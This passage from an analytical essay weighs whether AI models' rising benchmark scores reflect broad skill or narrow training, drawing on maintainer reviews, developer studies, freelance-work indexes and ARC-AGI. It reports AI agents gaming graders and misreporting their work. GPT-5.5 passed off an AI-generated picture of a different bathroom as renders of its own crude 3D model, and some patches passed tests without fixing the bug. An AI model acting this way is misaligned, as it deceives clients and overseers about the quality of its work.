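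The remaining explanations are practice on look-alike tasks and broader skill. No one can measure how much of the gain came from each using these scores alone, without the labs' own figures. In the Surge experiment, training on 1,700 tasks added 4.7 points on SWE-bench Pro and more on less similar tests. If labs' training works the same way on a larger scale, much of what their models gained from look-alike tasks also helps on other well-specified coding tasks.

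Faults in SWE-bench Pro had been holding scores down. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI repaired the benchmark. They fixed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. One repaired task called for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. A hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the old instructions didn't tell the model to drop the ending from "Sample.app". Every earlier configuration failed, and all five systems passed once the instructions included this requirement. Of 27 tasks whose instructions the team repaired, 18 had not been solved by any earlier configuration, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those.

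Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired set without being able to look up the answers. Some of the new instructions may make tasks easier than their builders intended, though most state something the tests already required. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that the original fixes are older than the models, so memory may still help.

### Scores on private and newer tests

Newer benchmarks are designed to keep the answers out of training data altogether. DeepSWE has 113 original tasks whose solutions never became part of a public project. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks by engineers from the freelancing company Toptal, which keeps 76 of them private. A typical request is 148 words long, and the engineer's solution changes 471 lines. Graders give partial credit but cap the score of a change that misses an essential property. In some tasks, a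 change that a maintainer would reject outright gets zero.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro V2 | Its 51 hardest tasks | DeepSWE v1.1 | ExpertCrowd-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 71.4–72.3% | 67.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% | 71.4–72.3% | 63.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% | – | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% | 71.4–72.3% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | – | 71.4–72.3% | 32.5% |

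(The four DeepSWE scores all lie within the range shown.)

The models rank differently on different tests. Fable 5.1 is slightly ahead of Astra on SWE-bench Pro V2 but 17 points behind it on ExpertCrowd-SWE. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is third on DeepSWE, less than a point behind the leader, but sixth of seven on ExpertCrowd-SWE, with less than half the leader's score.

These results do not clearly show that some developers trained for the public format while others acquired broader skill. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose their final 100 tasks because current models found them difficult, so low scores were guaranteed. The scores also include partial credit, which makes them hard to compare with a pass rate. Opus 5.5 earned full credit in only 26.6% of its attempts. The models used different tools on the two benchmarks, and no human engineers took the new test under the same conditions to show how hard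 it is.

Comparing scores with SWE-rebench, which Badertdinov and colleagues keep updating with new GitHub issues, can lead to the same mistake. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% of the 110 newer SWE-rebench tasks. People had screened the Verified tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests, while software collected the SWE-rebench tasks, and nobody matched the two sets for difficulty. A model that had never trained on anything like SWE-bench might show a similar drop.

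Neither comparison has a control like GSM1k, which matched GSM8K in difficulty. A harder test can change models' ranks as well as lower their scores, because harder tasks can reveal differences that easy ones hide. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Astra tie on the 591 easier tasks of SWE-bench Pro V2, but Astra solves 46 of the 51 hardest and Gemini solves 30, with the same format and grader. Dan and colleagues picked those 51 partly because several families of model had failed them, which may exaggerate the gap. Even so, two models can score nearly the same on a benchmark and have very different abilities on harder work without either having trained for the test. These scores also don't measure whether a project would accept the code, which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied by asking maintainers to review it.

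## How benchmark-passing agents do in real projects

In March 2026, METR published a study that kept SWE-bench Verified's issues but replaced the automatic tests with review by maintainers, the people who look after a project's code. Maintainers decide whether to merge a pull request, or accept it into the main code. They care whether the change works, but also whether it fits the project and others can maintain it.

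The date-counting bug from earlier shows how the two standards can differ. An agent could leave the faulty function in place, add a corrected copy, and use the copy only for the dates in the bug report. The tests would pass, but a maintainer would probably reject the change because the project would have two versions of the same function, one of them still wrong.

### Maintainers as graders

Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Nobody told the maintainers which patches were AI-written.

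The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the patches at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so most of the rejected ones were close. METR treats 68% as the highest score anyone could expect and divides each model's score by it. A model whose patches the maintainers accept on 34% of issues therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

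On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: poor code quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions; breaking other code; and failing to fix the reported problem despite passing the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches that didn't fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, patches for many issues went from failing the tests to passing them with poor-quality code.

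METR also converted both sets of scores into a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. These figures are unstable because SWE-bench's tasks don't vary much in length, but the difference is large enough to matter to anyone who forecasts from such numbers.

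The human baseline could be off in either direction. Maintainers may have recognized some of the old patches, which would make the 68% baseline too high and the models' adjusted scores too low. METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, but OpenAI's audit found that working fixes can fail some of SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches on 27 issues and found one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. Correcting for this barely changed the results, though the 31 patches weren't a random sample.

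The biggest caveat is that the agents got only one attempt. A human contributor usually gets comments from a reviewer, revises the patch and submits it again, and the 47 human patches had been through the projects' real review process. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems with style and conventions, and it doesn't claim that the agents can't write acceptable code.

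### Is this narrow skill?

The 24-point gap arises mostly because the tests check only part of the job, and partly because nobody told the agents what the maintainers would want. It can't come from agents being less skilled at unfamiliar tasks, because the test results and the maintainers' judgments are for the same patches.

Training could still be responsible for the bad code. A model rewarded only for passing tests isn't rewarded for writing code that people like to maintain, much as the models in the IFBench experiments weren't rewarded for answering the question. But one of METR's comparisons isn't what we would expect from a lab that trains only for the score. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of passing patches, 60 and 63, and the main improvement was in code quality. Either Anthropic had trained for something the tests don't measure, or better code was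 a side effect of other training. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches, but its code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

If training environments modeled on benchmarks produce narrow skills, the gap between scores from the tests and scores from maintainers should widen as labs move their training closer to the benchmark. Test scores did rise faster, by 9.6 points a year, but this result is fragile. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if METR counts only models that were state of the art at release. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to narrow.

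Even if the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance clearly widened, the change would be hard to interpret. Suppose maintainers accept half of the patches that pass the tests and none that fail. If a model's pass rate rises from 40% to 80%, the share of its patches that maintainers accept rises from 20% to 40%. The gap doubles from 20 points to 40, though the passing patches are no worse.

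### Developers with and without AI

A blind review of finished patches leaves out the developer who would normally supervise the agent. In early 2025, METR tested experienced open-source developers working with AI. The developers picked tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), according to a follow-up (METR, 2026).

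This surprised many people, including METR, because leading models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified's issues on their own. The maintainer review makes it a little less surprising. If half of an agent's apparently correct patches need more work, a developer has to find out which half, and one who knows the project well may be quicker writing the fix alone. The extra time would go to checking and correcting the agent's work, which could happen with a broadly skilled assistant too.

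METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, did not reproduce the slowdown found in its first. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

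METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks, because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit. (It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which can't have helped recruitment.)

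People who refuse paid work to avoid giving up a tool presumably find it useful on real tasks, which suggests that the agents' skill isn't confined to benchmarks. The evidence isn't strong, though, because METR's earlier trial showed that developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite wrong.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows developers for longer and includes newer models. It analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one mid-sized software company, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

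They reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

Not all of the increase came from AI. To estimate how much did, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers in the same months as a control. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice, because they attribute the steep rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

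The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the gain didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces, which would be the easiest way to game a public target. New features and bug fixes increased faster than the total, so the extra pull requests weren't mostly routine chores. Developers were also active on about one more day a month, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain.

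This is some of the better evidence against the claim that such training produces narrow skills. The code was private, so the models couldn't have memorized the fixes, and developers were building features for paying customers in several programming languages. If practice on benchmark-like tasks had produced skills that worked only on such tasks, adopting these tools should have made much less difference. But the company was an unusually favorable place to try them, because it makes AI products itself and put no limit on what developers could spend.

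Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but the estimate for older ones was 12%, which was not statistically significant. A critic might point to this gap as evidence of narrow skills. The company's oldest code dates from 2012 and is written in Ruby, while the original SWE-bench is all Python, so the older code may have been further from what the models had practiced.

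But SWE-bench's issues come mostly from long-established projects, so training on them should prepare a model for old code. Missing context is at least as likely an explanation. An old private codebase is full of decisions that nobody wrote down, and a new employee would struggle with it too. He and colleagues can't separate the effect of the code's age from the effect of the technology it uses.

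### What a merge is worth

The company's results seem at first to contradict METR's. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and after controlling for author, month and size, developers merged AI-authored ones as often as others. METR's maintainers, however, would have rejected half of the patches that passed the tests.

The company's agents were newer than METR's, and each had a developer who gave it instructions and sent it back to try again, feedback that METR's agents lacked. But the company's standard for merging had also changed. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

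A merge rate is a weak measure of quality when the people and programs deciding on merges have become more lenient, as He and colleagues acknowledge. What happens after a merge is better evidence. If bad code had been getting through, developers should have had to undo more of it, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures would miss code that works today but becomes hard to maintain in three years, which is the kind of problem METR's maintainers complained about.

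Open-source projects also review code less than they used to. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review, and that those from people with no ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. The human review rate held steady at about 80% for pull requests without traces of AI, and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with them. The difference disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very productive accounts may be responsible for it. In any case, a merged patch from 2026 is weaker evidence of good code than one from 2023.

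### More code than releases

Pull requests are also only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's summary, *AI boosts worker productivity*.

If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would now involve more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 divided by 1.3). Some of that could be waste, such as code that developers throw away or features nobody asked for. But a bottleneck outside the model would also produce this difference. Before a release, people must agree on what to include, test the parts together, review the changes and write to customers. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent coding. Coding 2.8 times as fast would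 cut the total to about 74 hours if the other work took as long as before, which would allow about 35% more releases.

The 40% figure is invented, but the arithmetic shows that a large gain in coding can come with only a small gain in releases, even if the code is perfectly good. This partly answers Sutskever's puzzle about why models with such high scores have had so little economic impact. A model could be as capable as its benchmark scores imply and still barely change the number of finished products.

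### Freelance jobs

Labs have trained for software work more than any other kind. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a wider range of work, with 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and game development. The researchers bought the completed jobs from freelancers, most of whom they found on Upwork. In one project, a client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring, changed to hold a differently shaped stone.

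Each project consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work the professional delivered. The median job took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took over 100 hours. The team keeps 230 of the projects private to prevent leaks.

Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's does. The majority decides, and the evaluators agree 94% of the time. The main score is the automation rate, the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

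When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 2.1%, though it had passed the tests on about two-thirds of the SWE-bench issues in METR's sample. Across all the agents, evaluators judged 46% of deliverables to be of poor quality and 36% incomplete, and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. In one typical failure, an agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

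The graders were people who looked at the whole job, so partial grading can't explain these low scores. Missing context explains a small part at most, because the briefs contained enough information for the work, though agents couldn't ask the client questions. The agents were bad at these jobs, and Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to check and correct their own work, especially where that means looking at a building from several angles or playing a game. The successes were in sound effects, logos, reports and charts made with code.

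We would expect this pattern if training on benchmark-like tasks produced narrow skills, since text and code dominate both benchmarks and training. We would also expect it if models were just worse at seeing and hearing than at reading, whatever they practice on. The index also left out some work that might have suited the agents, such as back-end programming, which was too hard to evaluate on the project's website.

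### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best score has since risen sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 projects in 240. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

Part of the increase comes from better conditions. The earliest agents had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the agent that did the work then revised it. The Center says this feedback, which again is the kind METR's agents never got, improved results.

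Still, a rise of this size on private projects in dozens of file formats is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the charge. Labs can't have trained on the test items, and few of the projects look like SWE-bench or a mathematics exam. Either skills learned elsewhere carried over, or labs had widened their training to include such work. Barber and Denain's interviews give some support to the second explanation, at least for office tasks. If that explanation is right, labs are moving their training closer to paid work, the opposite of what critics accuse them of.

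The index also gives reason to be cautious about automatic graders. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The center set the judge's threshold to match human graders on four earlier models, then tested the judge on two new ones.

| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
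| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted two to three times as much of the new models' work as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of its 3D model. The 3D model it built was crude and misshapen, so it used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a different bathroom. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around to notice this. AI agents are still bad at doing that.

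If a lab used a judge like this to train a model on freelance work, the faked picture would earn a reward, and training would encourage more fakes. A wider range of training tasks wouldn't solve this, just as adding more constraints didn't solve it in instruction following.

Even a perfect score on the index would not mean that AI could replace freelancers. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to accompany real usefulness, but point out that its tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve teamwork or talking to the client.

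### Work that depends on context

Epoch AI has tried to cover some of what such benchmarks leave out by testing agents on its own staff's work. The 11 tasks include designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The agents must gather context and use tools as employees do, and Epoch holds them to the same standard as employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% on the grading criteria.

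An editor may need longer to repair an article that meets 65% of the criteria than to write a new one, so that figure doesn't mean two-thirds of the work is done. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. Two of the six lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

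Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how well models do real work. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, they favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test, like students preparing for the SAT. Only the last reason bears on whether training environments modeled on benchmarks produce narrow skills. A total score of 65% doesn't show how much each reason contributes, and a model could lose the other 35% just because it doesn't know what colleagues decided last month.

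OpenAI's internal figures are more useful here because they separate types of work. The Russian technology site iXBT reports them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and evaluation and 25% at writing the code that runs models for users.

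The order of some of these tasks is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if resemblance to coding benchmarks mattered most. Watching over a training run is nothing like fixing a GitHub issue, while writing code for a running system is at least related to it. OpenAI also has good reason to want agents that can write such code, and plenty of examples to train them on. But the tasks may differ in difficulty, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

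## ARC-AGI: puzzles designed to resist preparation

Labs can practice for SWE-bench because repository bugs are much alike. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a test for which practice shouldn't help, because every item follows its own rule, which the test-taker has to discover on the spot. He argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how skilled it already is. By this definition, a program that plays Go superbly after millions of practice games has shown great skill but little intelligence.

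The test is now called ARC-AGI, after artificial general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, runs it. Models have mastered the second of its three versions and, under some conditions, the third, so either labs found a way to prepare for the test or models have become better at learning new things.

### One puzzle

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the first two versions of ARC-AGI. A task starts with demonstrations, usually about three. Each demonstration is a pair of colored grids, an input and an output, and each grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns. The test-taker then gets a new input and has two attempts to produce the right output.

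Suppose the first input has a blue shape of five cells in the top left corner, a red shape of two cells and a single green cell. Only the blue shape remains in the output. The rule could be to keep the blue shape, the shape in the top left, or the largest shape. In the second demonstration, the largest shape is red and at the bottom, and it is the only one that remains, which rules out the first two possibilities. The test input has one large yellow shape and two small blue ones. Most people would delete the blue ones, although no demonstration contained any yellow.

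Solving the puzzles requires only a few basic concepts, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children typically have before age four. A language model receives each grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9 rather than as colors.

### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1 but requires several steps of reasoning, such as applying one rule after another. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest version, reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task.

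ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a handful of controls, but gets no instructions. It has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is:

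S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1% on that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15.

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept the games that at least two finished, so a typical person wouldn't finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the play logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

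### Public, semi-private and private sets

ARC Prize divides the tasks in each version of ARC-AGI into sets by who can see them. Anyone can study the public tasks. ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private tasks, but it has to send them to a company's servers when it tests a commercial model, so they could leak. It uses the fully private set for its competition and shows it to very few partners. Scores for the leading commercial models normally come from the semi-private set.

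ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one, and the two sets are similar. ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games, compared with 55 semi-private and 55 fully private ones. The private games are harder, and their designers deliberately gave them different mechanics from the public ones.

### The scores

ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75% at about $200 per task and 88% at more than $1,000 per task, according to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for 49 cents per task.

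ARC-AGI-2 fell much faster, and so did ARC-AGI-3.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Best at the time | 3.0% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | – | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% |

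Google says ARC Prize verified the 84.6% on the semi-private set, in a passage quoted by D-Machine, a commenter on a programmers' forum. The 95.0% comes from a table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 came late and suddenly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1% in May 2026.

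### How practice can beat a private test

ARC Prize was among the first to question the scores on its own puzzles. In its review of the year, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that models were overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 even though the official test tasks were private. It said this was happening "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell", and that it didn't know how much the overfitting had helped.

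Keeping a test set private doesn't prevent a lab from training a model on similar puzzles, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a lab could do this. The lab asks a model to invent puzzles in the ARC format and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeats the process. This can produce millions of puzzles. Some might be about keeping the largest shape, the most common color or the only shape with a hole. A private puzzle would then nearly always resemble one the model had practiced, and the model could choose a rule it already knew instead of discovering one.

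When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt presented grids of digits and didn't mention ARC or colors. Yet the model wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's displays use those colors for 3 and 6. Chollet and colleagues conclude from this that ARC data is well represented in the model.

This shows that the model recognized the test, but not that Google trained it on millions of imitations. ARC's color code has been public since 2019, and a model could have learned it from ordinary web pages. The code alone is also not enough to solve a puzzle. Language models without reasoning training still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, though many were presumably trained on the same pages.

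Competition entries provide better evidence that practice on ARC-style puzzles can raise scores, because their builders describe how they trained their models. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) lists public tools for generating such puzzles. NVIDIA's team, which won the 2025 competition, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles to train a 4-billion-weight model that solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. NVIDIA says it outperformed far larger models. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million weights, trained from scratch in a few hours on ARC data alone. It solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks.

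Cognizant's model can't hold a conversation or write a program, so a model can score 76% on ARC-AGI-1 without general ability. But the same model solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Practice on ARC puzzles helped much less when the puzzles were harder, even in the same format. The leading commercial models score far higher than any of these specialized systems. That may be because they have broader ability, or because their labs generate far more practice puzzles than a competition team can afford.

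### Two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness that runs the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives scores on the semi-private games for two harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

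The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the record of play when that record gets too long.

OpenAI had complained about the official setup in July. Its staff noticed that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, a limit that is reached quickly with grids of 4,096 cells. With both features changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

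Some press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement for two models released in the same year.

Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimization. It is doubtful that this describes the Provider Adapter, because keeping a record of reasoning helps in almost any long task. OpenAI says it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with human players fairer.

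A harness designed for these particular games could give different results. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concludes that such engineering doesn't carry over to unseen games. Its example supports a slightly weaker conclusion, since the game with the big improvement wasn't one of the original three. But the gains were erratic, and ARC Prize reports that an entrant in the 2026 competition also found that results on public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones.

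Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, has since claimed an even higher score with an older model. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, and such a score means little unless the games were private. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

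### Absorbed into training, or better at learning?

Scores may have risen because labs built each version of ARC-AGI into their training, turning a test of novelty into a test of practice, or because models became better at learning unfamiliar things. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the same question about o3's success on ARC-AGI-1.

If labs trained models specifically for ARC-AGI-2, models that excel at it should do poorly on a new format until labs have had time to train for it. The scores roughly fit this prediction. One Google model scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026. The next month, another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3.

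But a low score at launch was almost guaranteed. ARC Prize builds each version to be easy for humans and hard for AI, and it wouldn't have released games that models of the time could already play. The formula for the score also keeps early results low. A model that finished the first level of every five-level game with twice as many actions as a person, and no other level, would score only 1.7%. And the standard harness made the games harder than they needed to be. While GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, it could play Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game that came out after its training data ended. (That game does have an older, well-documented predecessor.)

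The fast rise is also hard to interpret. Labs had seen three of the games in July 2025 and 25 by the launch, which is enough to start generating imitations. The scoring formula also exaggerates the rise. A model that completes every level with twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and halving its actions raises its score to 100%.

Astra's near-perfect result is harder to explain by practice than the ARC-AGI-2 scores were. The hidden games have different mechanics from the public ones, so training only on imitations of the public games would not have prepared a model well. A lab could get around this by generating thousands of games with varied mechanics. Even if OpenAI did this, Astra still had to apply that practice to games that their designers had made unlike the published examples. A skill that transfers to such games isn't very narrow, at least within grid games.

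With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more actions than people to explore them. One would expect Astra's efficiency from a system that learns quickly, but also from one that had practiced on such games, which the human testers were seeing for the first time.

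*ARC-AGI-3* warns that a model trained on a dense enough sample of similar tasks may no longer need to adapt during the test. With the adapter, Astra still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to none, which fits the practice explanation rather well. The model could still adapt by learning from the results of its moves and writing notes, but such a high score without extended reasoning is surprising for games meant to be entirely new.

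ARC Prize had also run the semi-private games through OpenAI's servers when it tested earlier models. It considers the risk of a leak small, and there is no sign that OpenAI trained on the games. A high score on the fully private set would settle the question of a leak, but only OpenAI's training records could show whether Astra had practiced on similar games.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence. It points out that its games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most real problems. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems improving themselves.

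The first scores on the next benchmark will probably be low again, for the same reason as before, so the ranking of the models would be more informative. If Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice on grid games, it should mostly disappear in a new format, leaving Astra about level with models that scored 8% or 30%. If Astra is better at learning in general, it should lead from the first day, before any lab has had time to prepare. ARC-AGI-3's launch didn't allow this comparison for the models that had done well on ARC-AGI-2, because all four models on its first leaderboard scored 0.5% or less.

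## Whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards broadens or narrows ability

Outsiders can't check how OpenAI trained Astra, but researchers can train small open models themselves and test them before and after. Their experiments address two disputes. One is whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. The other is whether training in one subject helps in another, which matters here because the charge assumes that skill declines with distance from the training tasks.

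### Counting several attempts

An ordinary score can't settle whether a model has gained new abilities, because it rises either way. Researchers therefore give models many attempts at each problem and calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

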